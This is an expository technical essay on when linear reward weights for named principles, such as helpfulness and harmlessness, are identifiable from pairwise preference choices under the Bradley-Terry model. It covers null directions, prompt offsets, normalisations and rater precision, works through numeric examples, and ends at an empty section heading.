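# Identifiability of linear reward weights under the Bradley-Terry preference model

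## From pairwise choices to principle weights

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person or an AI model preferred. Developers of large language models collect many of these records, partly because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They usually then fit a reward model, which gives every response a number, and train the language model towards responses with high numbers. Researchers can also use the choices to describe whoever made them. They score each response on named principles, fit a weight to each principle so that the weighted scores predict the choices, and interpret the weights as a summary of how much each principle counted. They might conclude, for example, that "this dataset weights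 helpfulness twice as heavily as harmlessness". Identifiability is the question of whether even an unlimited number of choices could establish such a claim.

Two papers come close to inferring principle weights from pairwise choices. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to score responses on 13 features, including helpfulness and factuality, and fitted coefficients to 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. It interpreted each coefficient as the importance of that feature for predicting human judgements. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset for 19 features, then regressed a reward model's scores, rather than the raters' choices, on those labels. The coefficient for harmlessness was 2.09, compared with −0.85 for an earlier reward model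 that had never trained on the dataset. These coefficients describe the reward models, and they are an indirect guide to what the raters valued because the later model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that annotators sometimes favour assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. Extracting a readable list of principles from their choices would expose such habits. The paper extracts its lists in plain language and calls them a lossy, "non-unique" compression of the feedback. Numerical weights can also be non-unique, although they look more like measurements.

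A claim about how a dataset weighs principles is really a claim about its raters, and it holds only if they meet two conditions. First, they must judge each pair on its own. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes a person who wants an automated rule to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately. That person's preference in one case depends on what the rule does in the others, which an isolated comparison cannot record. Second, raters must reduce everything they care about to a single difference in score, so that even a difficult choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers registers only as a small difference. Flanigan and Si show that the standard choice models, including Bradley-Terry, correspond exactly to the case in which both conditions hold.

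Saying that one principle is weighted "twice as heavily" as another also requires the reward to be linear in the principle scores, and a point of helpfulness to be meaningfully comparable to a point of harmlessness. In addition, no other weights may produce the same choices, a condition that can fail even when all the others hold.

### The model

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between rewards and choices. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 for tournaments, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the history in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each player has a positive strength and wins with a probability equal to that strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. With r for the logarithm of strength, and responses in place of players, this becomes

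P(response 1 chosen over response 0) = σ(r₁ − r₀), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which increases from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the two rewards are equal. Equivalently, the log-odds of the choice equal the reward gap.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what this assumes about annotators. Every response has a fixed true utility. An annotator comparing two responses adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the formula above. A Gaussian distribution gives a different model with a similar curve.

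In a tournament each player meets many opponents, and one can estimate a separate strength for everybody. Chatbot leaderboards work this way: Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Reward modelling has no such luxury, because a given response typically appears in one comparison and never again. The remedy, which Sun and colleagues trace to Springall in 1973, is to make the reward a linear combination of measured features. Here the features are principle scores, numbers saying how well a response satisfies each principle. Collect the scores of a response in a vector φ and the reward weights in a vector w, and the reward is

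r = w·φ.

The reward gap is then w·φ₁ − w·φ₀ = w·d, where d = φ₁ − φ₀ is the score difference between the two responses. The model uses only this difference, so helpfulness scores of 4 and 3 have the same effect as scores of 2 and 1.

Fitting w is now a familiar exercise. Write y = 1 when the rater chose response 1 and y = 0 otherwise, and choose the w that maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

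y log σ(w·d) + (1 − y) log σ(−w·d).

This is logistic regression with d as the predictor and no intercept, because the numbering of the responses is arbitrary. With an intercept a, the model would give response 1 the probability σ(a + w·d). If the numbers were swapped, it would give the other response the probability σ(a − w·d), and the two probabilities add up to one only if a = 0. A non-zero intercept would represent a preference for whichever response is numbered first. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies this method to a language model's choices between options with five attributes. It divides each attribute difference by the attribute's range before fitting, then rescales the weights so that the largest has magnitude 100.

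For example, suppose the claim is exactly right and the raters' weights for helpfulness and harmlessness are w = (2, 1). Response 1 is one point more helpful than response 0 and half a point less harmless, so d = (1, −0.5). The reward gap is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5, so raters pick response 1 with probability σ(1.5), or about 82% of the time. The ratio of the weights determines how raters trade one principle against the other. Here, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for two lost points of harmlessness, so raters split evenly at d = (1, −2).

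### Where the scores come from

The meaning of a weight on "helpfulness" depends on how the helpfulness scores were produced. Sometimes people assign them, as in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), where at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its guidelines mostly derive from those of the earlier *HelpSteer* (2023), which define helpfulness as how useful and helpful the response is overall. This is already close to a rating of the whole answer. Agreement between annotators varied a great deal by attribute. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.465 to 0.791 for helpfulness after clearer guidelines and heavy filtering, but only reached 0.428 for coherence.

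AI annotators are cheaper than human ones. Go and colleagues used a separate prompt for each feature to get a numerical score, while Revel and colleagues asked for yes-or-no labels. Findeis and colleagues had a language model label each pair, for each principle, as favouring the first response, favouring the second, or not relevant. These labels could be coded directly as score differences of +1, −1 or 0. The choice of annotator affects the results. Revel and colleagues warn that some of their labels may vary between labelling models, and when Go and colleagues switched between GPT-3.5 and the smaller Flan-T5, the coefficients changed, though their order mostly stayed the same.

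Scores can also come from a reward model with several outputs, or heads. Wang and colleagues trained one whose last layer turns the model's internal representation of a response into five numbers, one per rated attribute. ArmoRM, the reward model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), likewise produces attribute scores from a final linear layer, but then combines them with a gating network. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, the gate takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 mixture weights that sum to one. The effective weights therefore change from prompt to prompt, so there is no single w to report. For example, ArmoRM could weight one attribute twice as heavily as another on a medical question and half as heavily on a request for a poem.

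Ordinary neural reward models also compute the reward as a weighted sum, but of very different features. Liu and colleagues describe φ as a hidden state of the language model, with 768 coordinates for the small GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. These coordinates have no names, and nobody publishes their individual weights as findings about human values. If two weight vectors give the same rewards, either can be used. When the features are named principles, the weights themselves are the finding, so it is a problem if a second vector fits equally well.

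### What unlimited data would settle

In the earlier example with true weights w = (2, 1), suppose every comparison has the same score difference, d = (1, −0.5). As the number of raters grows without limit, the share choosing response 1 approaches 0.82 and the log-odds approach 1.5. The data therefore establish only that w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 1.5. The true weights satisfy this equation, but so do (3, 3), which weights the principles equally, and (1.5, 0), which gives harmlessness no weight.

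| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Choice probability at d = (1, −0.5) | At d = (0, 1) | At d = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (3, 3) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Adding another kind of comparison identifies the weights. If some pairs differ only in harmlessness, by one point, raters with the true weights pick the more harmless response 73% of the time. This implies that w₂ = 1, and the earlier equation then gives w₁ = 2.

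Weights are *identified* when only one weight vector can produce the true choice probabilities for the comparisons in the data. Fang and colleagues define the term this way for the strengths of individual players, conditional on who played whom. The choice probabilities can be defined without a model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define them as the chance that one response wins, given the prompt, the pair of responses, and the fact that the two were compared. They treat this conditional preference distribution as the basic object that comparison data encode.

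Whether the weights can be identified therefore depends on how the model maps weights to probabilities, and a better fitting procedure cannot make them identifiable. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the same point, treating identifiability as a property of the preference model that generates the data, not of the learning algorithm. This is easy to miss in practice because software returns weights even when the data do not determine them. Many fits, including the one in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, add an L2 penalty, which favours small weights. On the one-comparison dataset above, a very light L2 penalty would select the shortest vector that satisfies the equation, (1.2, −0.6), and a reader would conclude from the negative weight that the raters dislike harmlessness.

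Estimation error is a separate problem, which more data reduces. With 100 independent choices at d = (1, −0.5), the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.26; with 10,000 it is about 0.026. The larger sample makes the equation for the weights ten times more precise, but it is still only one equation for two weights. Small samples can also cause problems unrelated to identification. Fang and colleagues note that a player who wins every match gets an infinite estimated strength, even when the true strengths are identified.

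*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that intervals can be well calibrated with very little data. In simulations under the paper's own model and prior, nominal 90% intervals for the scaled weights covered the true values 88.9% of the time after only 10 comparisons. But the paper also stresses that the number of comparisons does not by itself determine how much uncertainty remains. A null direction is a change in the weights that alters no reward difference in the data, and the likelihood stays flat along it however many comparisons are collected.

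A third kind of failure comes from a wrong model, which can produce unique, precisely estimated weights that don't match any rater's. For example, if preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no rewards reproduce them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit still converges to the member of the model family closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over the pairs in the dataset.

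### Invariance

An *invariance* is a change to the reward or the weights that leaves a specified object unchanged. Doubling the weights from (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles every reward gap. Response 1 still beats response 0, so the ranking is invariant, but the choice probability rises from 0.82 to 0.95 if rater precision, the sharpness with which choices respond to reward differences, stays fixed. Changing the weights from (2, 1) to (3, 3) leaves the probability at d = (1, −0.5) unchanged but reverses the ranking of some other pairs. For example, at d = (1, −1.5), the gap goes from +0.5 to −1.5.

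Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) build a general framework on this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They characterise each source of data by the changes to the reward that leave the data the same, and each use of a reward by the changes that don't affect the outcome of that use. Ambiguity in the data is harmless for a given use when every reward consistent with the data would serve that use equally well.

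Definitions of success differ on this point. Fang and colleagues require recovery of the same parameters, whereas *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* requires only a reward that leads to equivalent behaviour. The weaker standard is often enough for training a policy, meaning a model that chooses responses. Shen and colleagues can tolerate fewer changes to the weights, because they use them directly as proportions for blending the parameters of several specialised models. The claim that helpfulness counts double also depends on the ratio of the weights, so any change to that ratio makes it false. Anyone using fitted weights therefore needs to know which changes to the weights the comparisons cannot rule out, and whether those changes matter for the intended use.

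## Additive shifts and the general test for identified weights

Adding the same amount to every reward is the simplest change that comparisons cannot rule out. Suppose raters repeatedly compare the items on a fixed list, and a researcher estimates a separate reward for each item, as on a chatbot leaderboard. If every reward rises by c, the gap between items i and j is (rᵢ + c) − (rⱼ + c) = rᵢ − rⱼ, so every choice probability stays the same. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can rank students' essays from teachers' comparisons, and sets the overall level of the scores by requiring them to sum to zero.

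One constraint is enough only if the comparisons link all the items. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) mentions a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. Suppose this person picks apples over oranges 73% of the time, a reward gap of 1, and bananas over grapes 88% of the time, a gap of 2. Rewards of 1 for apples, 0 for oranges, 2 for bananas and 0 for grapes fit these choices. So do rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 0, which add 3 to apples and oranges only. The person would pick apples over bananas 27% of the time under the original rewards and 88% of the time under the new ones. The data don't include that comparison, so they fit both sets of rewards equally well.

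The comparison graph has a point for each item and a line between any two items that raters have compared. A connected component is a group of items joined by chains of lines. The fruit fall into two components, and each has its own free constant. In general, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that two sets of rewards with equal gaps on all compared pairs differ by a constant on each component. This is because a change that preserves the gap between apples and oranges must shift both rewards by the same amount, and the same goes for every other item that a chain connects to them. If raters also compared oranges with bananas, the graph would be connected and only one constant would remain.

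### Offsets between prompts

Preference datasets for language models usually compare responses to the same prompt, so no line in the graph connects responses to different prompts. If a dataset has 20,000 prompts with one pair of responses each, its graph has 20,000 components. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any function c(x) of the prompt to r(x, y) leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. The term c(x) is a *prompt offset*.

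Offsets do not affect which response to a given prompt scores highest, but they do affect comparisons of scores between prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) study one use of such comparisons, keeping the best 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. For six reward models, they subtracted from each score the model's average score on separately generated responses to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. On 378 prompts from HelpSteer, this lowered the average human helpfulness rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on pairwise preferences. Their offsets were evidently informative, even though the pairwise objective leaves offsets unconstrained. Presumably the information came from how the networks generalise across prompts.

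Human ratings can supply information that the comparisons lack. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to match each prompt's average reward to its average human rating. The responses it selected were rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by an otherwise identical model without this target. The model without the target ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so choosing between the two by within-prompt accuracy would have meant picking the model that selected lower-rated responses.

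Another way to deal with offsets is to design a method in which they cancel. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) measures how the reward of one response changes between two prompts that differ only in demographic context. The offsets add the same amount, c(x′) − c(x), to this change for every response in a group, and the method's normalisation removes any amount common to the whole group.

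A corresponding problem arises for weights on named features when a feature is constant within each prompt, such as the prompt's length or whether it concerns medicine. Both responses have the same score on such a feature, so its entry in d is always zero and its weight could be anything. This can also happen with a genuine principle. If a dataset contains only innocuous prompts and every response gets full marks for harmlessness, the choices carry no information about the weight on harmlessness, however much the raters care about it.

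Comparisons across prompts would remove this ambiguity. If a rater chooses between response y to prompt x and response y′ to prompt x′, the gap contains c(x) − c(x′), which no longer cancels. When the responses to each of n prompts are already linked, n − 1 comparisons between prompts can connect the whole graph, leaving one overall constant. The model allows such comparisons, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that their results extend to them. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. They report that cross-prompt comparisons improved reward models, most of all when the responses to each prompt were very similar. But the judgement is an odd one to ask for. A rater choosing between a limerick and an explanation of a tax rule may simply prefer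 one of the prompts, and the estimated offset would include that preference.

### The null-space test

Shifts and constant features are both cases of a general result about linear rewards. This result assumes that rater precision is fixed, as the formula σ(w·d) does.

**Two weight vectors w and w + v give the same choice probabilities exactly when v·d = 0 for every compared pair.**

The logistic function σ is strictly increasing, so σ(w·d) and σ((w + v)·d) are equal exactly when w·d and (w + v)·d are equal, which means v·d = 0. Any non-zero v that meets the condition is a null direction.

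The comparison covariance matrix Σ, the average of ddᵀ over the comparisons, combines these conditions into one test. If v·d = 0 for every compared pair, then Σv, the average of d(v·d), is zero. Conversely, if Σv = 0, then vᵀΣv, the average of (v·d)², is zero, and an average of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so v·d = 0 for every compared pair. The null directions are therefore the non-zero solutions of Σv = 0, and **w is identified if and only if Σ has full rank**, meaning that there are no such solutions.

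Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, assume this condition and note that it holds exactly when the score differences span the whole space of weights. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, prove a version that also allows known linear constraints on the weights.

In the earlier example, where every comparison had d = (1, −0.5),

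Σ = [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.25]],

and its determinant is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The null direction is v = (1, 2), since 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0. Adding it to the true weights (2, 1) gives the rival (3, 3), and subtracting half of it gives the other rival, (1.5, 0). If half the comparisons have d = (0, 1) instead, the determinant is 0.25 and the ambiguity disappears.

Despite its name, Σ is a second-moment matrix, computed without subtracting the mean of d. If d = (1, −0.5) in every comparison, subtracting the mean would make Σ zero, even though the data still determine one combination of the weights. Swapping the numbers of the two responses replaces d with −d and leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so the arbitrary numbering does not affect Σ.

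With 13 features, the weights are identified only if the pairs' score differences span all 13 dimensions, however many pairs raters judge. Thirteen pairs are enough if their differences are linearly independent and raters judge each pair often enough to determine its choice probability. Latham and Moharrami add that a finite sample can lack full rank even when the population has it.

### Weights without a connected graph

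Since all responses share the same weights, the graph does not have to be connected for the weights to be identified. Li and Xu give an example with four items whose scores on two attributes are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Raters compare the first item with the second, and the third with the fourth. The graph has two components, so giving each item its own reward would leave two free constants, one per component. But the score differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are linearly independent, so the weights are identified. If the log-odds are 3 in favour of the second item over the first, and 1 in favour of the fourth over the third, then w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₁ − w₂ = 1, so w = (2, 1).

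Suppose raters compare only responses to the same prompt, and those comparisons link all the responses to each prompt. Adding a null direction v to the weights leaves every reward gap within a prompt unchanged, so v·φ must be the same for all responses to that prompt. The change in weights therefore only adds an offset to each prompt's rewards. For example, when principles are collinear, their score differences move together, and some weighted combination of their scores is constant within every prompt. If no nonzero combination of principle scores is constant within every prompt, the weights are identified, even with 20,000 components.

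Offsets that the principles cannot produce do not prevent the weights from being identified. Suppose the raters' true reward is w·φ + c(x), where c(x) reflects, say, how interesting they find the question. This term cancels from every comparison within a prompt, so the choices still identify w. The data could still support a claim that helpfulness counts twice as much as harmlessness, but not a claim that one answer is better than an answer to some other prompt. Comparing w·φ between prompts assumes that c(x) is the same for both, and nothing in the data supports that assumption.

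A free reward for each *response* is much more damaging. Suppose rᵢ = uᵢ + w·φᵢ, where uᵢ stands for everything about response i that the principles miss. Adding any v to w and subtracting v·φᵢ from each uᵢ leaves every reward unchanged. Fang and colleagues describe this as the item scores absorbing any covariate that stays fixed for an item. (Covariates that vary between comparisons, such as playing at home, can escape the problem.) Li and Xu discuss a standard remedy, which requires the uᵢ to sum to zero and to be orthogonal to each covariate across the items. On a connected graph, this yields unique weights. It attributes to the covariates everything they can explain linearly, a convention that the choice data cannot confirm. The usual model avoids the problem by omitting uᵢ, which assumes that the principles cover everything that matters to raters within a prompt.

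### Combinations of weights that remain identified

Even when Σ lacks full rank, for any fixed vector a, a·w is identified if and only if a lies in the span of the observed score differences.

If a is in the span, we can write a = k₁d₁ + … + kₘdₘ, where the dᵢ are observed differences. Then a·w = k₁(w·d₁) + … + kₘ(w·dₘ). Unlimited data would reveal each log-odds w·dᵢ, and so would determine a·w. If a is outside the span, it has a non-zero part v at right angles to every observed difference, so v is a null direction. Adding tv to the weights changes a·w by t times the squared length of v. Varying t can therefore give a·w any value without changing any choice probability.

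For a single weight, a has a 1 in that weight's position and zeros elsewhere. If every comparison has d = (1, −0.5), neither weight passes this test, and the data determine only multiples of w₁ − 0.5w₂. They predict choices at d = (2, −1), where the gap must be 3, but not at d = (0, 1). Some weights can still be identified when Σ is rank-deficient. Suppose prompt length is added as a third feature to helpfulness and harmlessness, and the comparisons vary the first two independently. Prompt length is the same for both responses in a comparison, so Σ has a null direction, but the helpfulness and harmlessness weights are both identified, and so is their ratio.

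Zhu and colleagues give an example in which two responses to one prompt have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so only w₂ is identified. The first response's reward, w₁ + w₂, is therefore not identified, but its reward relative to the second response is w₂, which is identified. For this reason, their algorithm can subtract a reference vector from the features before it calculates how uncertain a reward is.

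Zhu and colleagues measure the squared error of the fitted weights as the average squared error in the reward gaps over the compared pairs, plus a small regularisation term. At a fixed confidence level, their bound on this average shrinks in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of comparisons. An error along a null direction adds nothing to the average, so the bound can approach zero while individual weights remain arbitrarily wrong.

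### Shifts as a special case

The same framework covers separate rewards for a list of items if each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. The weights are then the item rewards. Comparing items i and j gives a d with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The condition v·d = 0 becomes vᵢ = vⱼ, so the null directions are the vectors that are constant on each component. As Zhu and colleagues observe, Σ is then a graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which points of a graph are joined. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states that when the graph is connected, the Laplacian has exactly one zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector has all entries equal. For the four fruit there are two zero eigenvalues, one for each component.

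### Normalisations

A normalisation is a rule for choosing one representative from a family of equivalent rewards or weights. Two common rules for item rewards are to set the reward of a reference item to zero and to make all the rewards sum to zero. Fang and colleagues note that, on a connected graph, any rule of the form b·u = 0 works as long as the entries of b do not sum to zero. Adding c to every reward changes b·u by c times the sum of those entries, so exactly one value of c satisfies the rule. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) point out in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that the shift remains free if the entries do sum to zero, as in the rule u₁ − u₂ = 0. That rule also forces two items to have equal rewards, whatever the raters chose.

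The valid rules all give the same gaps between items, with the same uncertainty, but different standard errors for the individual scores. A reference item has a standard error of zero by construction. Wu and colleagues show that a poorly chosen reference item can add its own uncertainty to all the other scores, and prove that the sum-to-zero rule minimises the total variance of the estimated scores.

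A third rule is to choose the minimum-norm solution, the shortest vector in the family, which a very light L2 penalty would also select. This rule works for any Σ. Li and Xu obtain a minimum-norm representative by projecting the true parameters onto the span of the compared differences, which preserves the choice probability of every compared pair. For item rewards on a connected graph, the minimum-norm rule is the same as making the rewards sum to zero.

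With principle weights, the choice of rule can change the finding. The following weights all fit the dataset in which every comparison has d = (1, −0.5).

| Rule | Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Choice probability at d = (1, −0.5) | At d = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | (2, 1) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Harmlessness as reference, w₂ = 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weights sum to zero | (1, −1) | 0.82 | 0.27 |
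| Minimum norm | (1.2, −0.6) | 0.82 | 0.35 |

Each rule returns a unique answer, but none returns the raters' weights. The overall level of item rewards can be fixed arbitrarily because it doesn't affect any comparison between items. The position of w along (1, 2), however, determines whether raters like, dislike or ignore harmlessness. The minimum-norm answer also depends on the units. If the harmlessness scores were twice as large, it would be (0.75, −0.75), which is (0.75, −1.5) in the original units.

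### When weights must sum to zero

Zhu and colleagues require the weights of their linear reward to sum to zero "to ensure the identifiability" of the true parameter. This requirement makes the weights unique only if no null direction has entries that sum to zero. If some null direction has entries that do not sum to zero, the requirement excludes no possible raters, because one can move any weights along that direction until they sum to zero without changing the choice probabilities. If there is no such direction, it excludes some possible raters.

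With one indicator per item and a connected graph, the only null direction is the vector of ones, and the requirement selects one representative from each family of rewards that differ only by an additive constant.

With principle scores and a full-rank Σ, the weights are already identified, so requiring them to sum to zero is an assumption about the raters. That assumption is false if their weights are (2, 1). Suppose half the comparisons have d = (1, −0.5) and half have d = (0, 1). With unlimited data, unrestricted logistic regression would recover (2, 1), while the best fit with weights that sum to zero is about (0.31, −0.31). This fit implies that raters choose the more harmless response 42% of the time when the only difference is one point of harmlessness, but the true figure is 73%.

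On a disconnected graph, the requirement removes one ambiguity and leaves others. For the four fruit, it rules out raising all the rewards together but still allows raising apples and oranges by 1 while lowering bananas and grapes by 1. Both problems can also occur at once. If helpfulness and harmlessness always differ by equal amounts, so that every d is a multiple of (1, 1), the null direction is (1, −1). Its entries sum to zero, so moving the weights along it still satisfies the requirement. The requirement w₁ + w₂ = 0 also forces every reward gap to be zero, so the model predicts an even split on every pair.

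In a remark, Zhu and colleagues give the more relevant condition, which is that Σ is invertible or all the permitted weights are orthogonal to its null space. Their bounds then hold without extra regularisation. They aim to find a good policy, not to interpret individual weights, and adding a dummy feature that is zero for every response would make their sum-to-zero requirement harmless, because its weight can take whatever value brings the sum to zero. Latham and Moharrami, who build on the same analysis, drop the sum requirement and assume instead that Σ has full rank.

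## The scale of the weights and the units of the scores

A full-rank Σ identifies the size of the weights as well as their ratio, but only because the formula σ(w·d) has no free parameter for rater noise. Some accounts suggest that choices cannot reveal size at all. Kaufmann and colleagues write that binary choices convey only the direction of a preference. SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* states that multiplying all utilities by a constant does not change the choice probabilities.

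Both claims are true in a narrower sense. A single label records only a direction, and the SAS claim holds if the noise grows by the same factor as the utilities. But if rater precision stays at 1, doubling the weights changes the choice probabilities, as in the earlier rise from 0.82 to 0.95, and the change would be detectable with unlimited data. The same holds when each item has its own reward. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) leaves only the additive constant free in that case.

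Because all pairs share the same weights, a researcher can estimate the scale of the weights from how often raters choose the lower-reward option across many different pairs, without asking them to judge any pair repeatedly. If a thousand pairs each have a reward gap of 1.5, raters should choose the lower-reward option in about 180 of them, compared with only about 47 if each gap is 3.

### Rater precision

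Now let the precision vary. With rater precision β, the choice probability is

P(response 1 chosen over response 0) = σ(β w·d).

Weights of (2, 1) with β = 1, (4, 2) with β = ½ and (200, 100) with β = 0.01 all give the same probabilities for every possible comparison. The data can identify only the product βw. If Σ has full rank, the data still determine the sign of each weight and the ratio between any two, because β is positive.

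The usual formula leaves out β by giving the noise a standard size. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this by fixing the shape of the distribution that each response's quality score follows. Standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, so a weight of 2 on helpfulness means one point of helpfulness shifts the reward by about 1.1 standard deviations of the noise. If the raters became twice as noisy but cared just as much about helpfulness, the fitted weight would fall to 1.

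Economists who model choices between goods, journeys or policies usually start from this ambiguity. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* writes the scale as a separate parameter, observes that only its products with the coefficients are identified, and sets it to 1 by convention. Hess and Rose's *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* points out that using this convention amounts to estimating the product. Reward modellers estimate the same quantities, which they call rewards.

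The difference matters when someone applies the weights elsewhere. Bierlaire warns that an unidentified scale still exists, and that users should remember this when applying the model in a specific context. Suppose a researcher fits (2, 1) to the choices of careful experts, then uses it to predict the choices of hurried raters who have the same values and half the precision. At d = (1, −0.5), the model predicts that 82% of the hurried raters will choose response 1, but only 68% would.

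Shen and colleagues instead require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and they estimate a temperature, which is 1/β. Weights of (2, 1) with β = 1 become (⅔, ⅓) with a temperature of ⅓, and the predictions stay the same. This convention fixes the scale, but it excludes raters who dislike a principle. For example, a rater who prefers shorter answers has a negative weight on verbosity.

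Their method also divides each score difference by its largest entry in absolute value, which assumes that scaling a difference up or down doesn't change how often raters choose each response. The differences (1, −0.5) and (2, −1) both become (1, −0.5), so they have the same choice probability under the model. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model on the original scores would choose response 1 in 82% of comparisons in the first case and 95% in the second.

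### Why noisy choices can reveal more

Suppose raters with weights (2, 1) never made a mistake. At d = (1, −0.5) they would all choose response 1, which shows only that w₁ − 0.5w₂ is positive. A second comparison at d = (0, 1) would show only that w₂ is positive, so the ratio w₁/w₂ could be anything above 0.5. If the raters instead chose noisily, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, their choice probabilities on the same two comparisons would identify (2, 1) exactly.

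Noiseless choices can narrow the ratio if some comparisons are close to the point of indifference. A rater who chooses response 1 at d = (1, −1.9) and response 0 at d = (1, −2.1) must have a ratio between 1.9 and 2.1. But no number of such choices determines the length of w. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which studies weighted scores for ranking items, sets every weight vector to length one because rescaling it does not change any ranking. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves a related result for sequential decision problems, where the actions of a person who follows a standard model of noisy choice can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than those of a fully rational person.

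Noise helps identify the scale only if mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. If raters picked the better response 90% of the time whatever the gap, the weights (2, 1) and (4, 2) would again be indistinguishable. Too much or too little noise also makes a finite sample less useful. The standard error is smallest relative to the gap when the log-odds are about 2.4, which means raters pick the better response 92% of the time. With 100 choices, the standard error is then about 15% of the gap, compared with twice the gap at log-odds of 0.1.

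All of this relies on knowing the form of the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) stresses that without assumptions about the noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences, not even their direction. For example, suppose the momentary gap in favour of response 1 is +1 on 82% of occasions and −6 on the other 18%. Raters choose response 1 on 82% of occasions, but the average gap is −0.26, in favour of response 0.

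Stronger assumptions about the noise let us infer more from choices. If the noise is symmetric, the majority choice reveals the direction of the preference. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, a larger majority means a larger gap. Converting an 82% majority into a gap of 1.5 requires a specific curve, such as the logistic. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can replace some of these assumptions, but most preference datasets record only the choice.

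The choice of curve usually affects the size of the weights far more than their ratio. Fitting a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1 to the shares of 82% and 73% gives weights of about (1.21, 0.62). These are much smaller than (2, 1), but their ratio is 1.97. The ratio is less stable when raters are nearly unanimous. If the logistic weights are (6, 3) and two responses are otherwise equal, raters choose a response that is one point more helpful 99.8% of the time and one that is one point more harmless 95.3% of the time. The Gaussian weights that match these shares have a ratio of about 1.7.

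The assumption that precision is the same for every pair matters more for the ratio. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if precision can differ freely between pairs, any rewards that put each compared pair in the right order can reproduce the choice probabilities. The choices then constrain the weights only through inequalities, as in the noiseless case. For instance, weights of (3, 3) give gaps of 1.5 at d = (1, −0.5) and 3 at d = (0, 1). With a precision of 1 for the first pair and ⅓ for the second, they match the choices of raters whose weights are (2, 1).

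Ignoring such differences can even reverse a ranking. The same paper has an example with three items, in which raters slightly prefer A to B and A to C, and prefer B to C by five times as much in log-odds. If the smaller log-odds are 0.1, the majorities are 52.5%, 52.5% and 62%. These majorities fit the order A, B, C if raters pay more attention to the last pair. But a Bradley-Terry fit with constant precision gives rewards of about 0.27 to A, 0.33 to B and 0 to C, which ranks B above A.

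### When a rule predicts every choice

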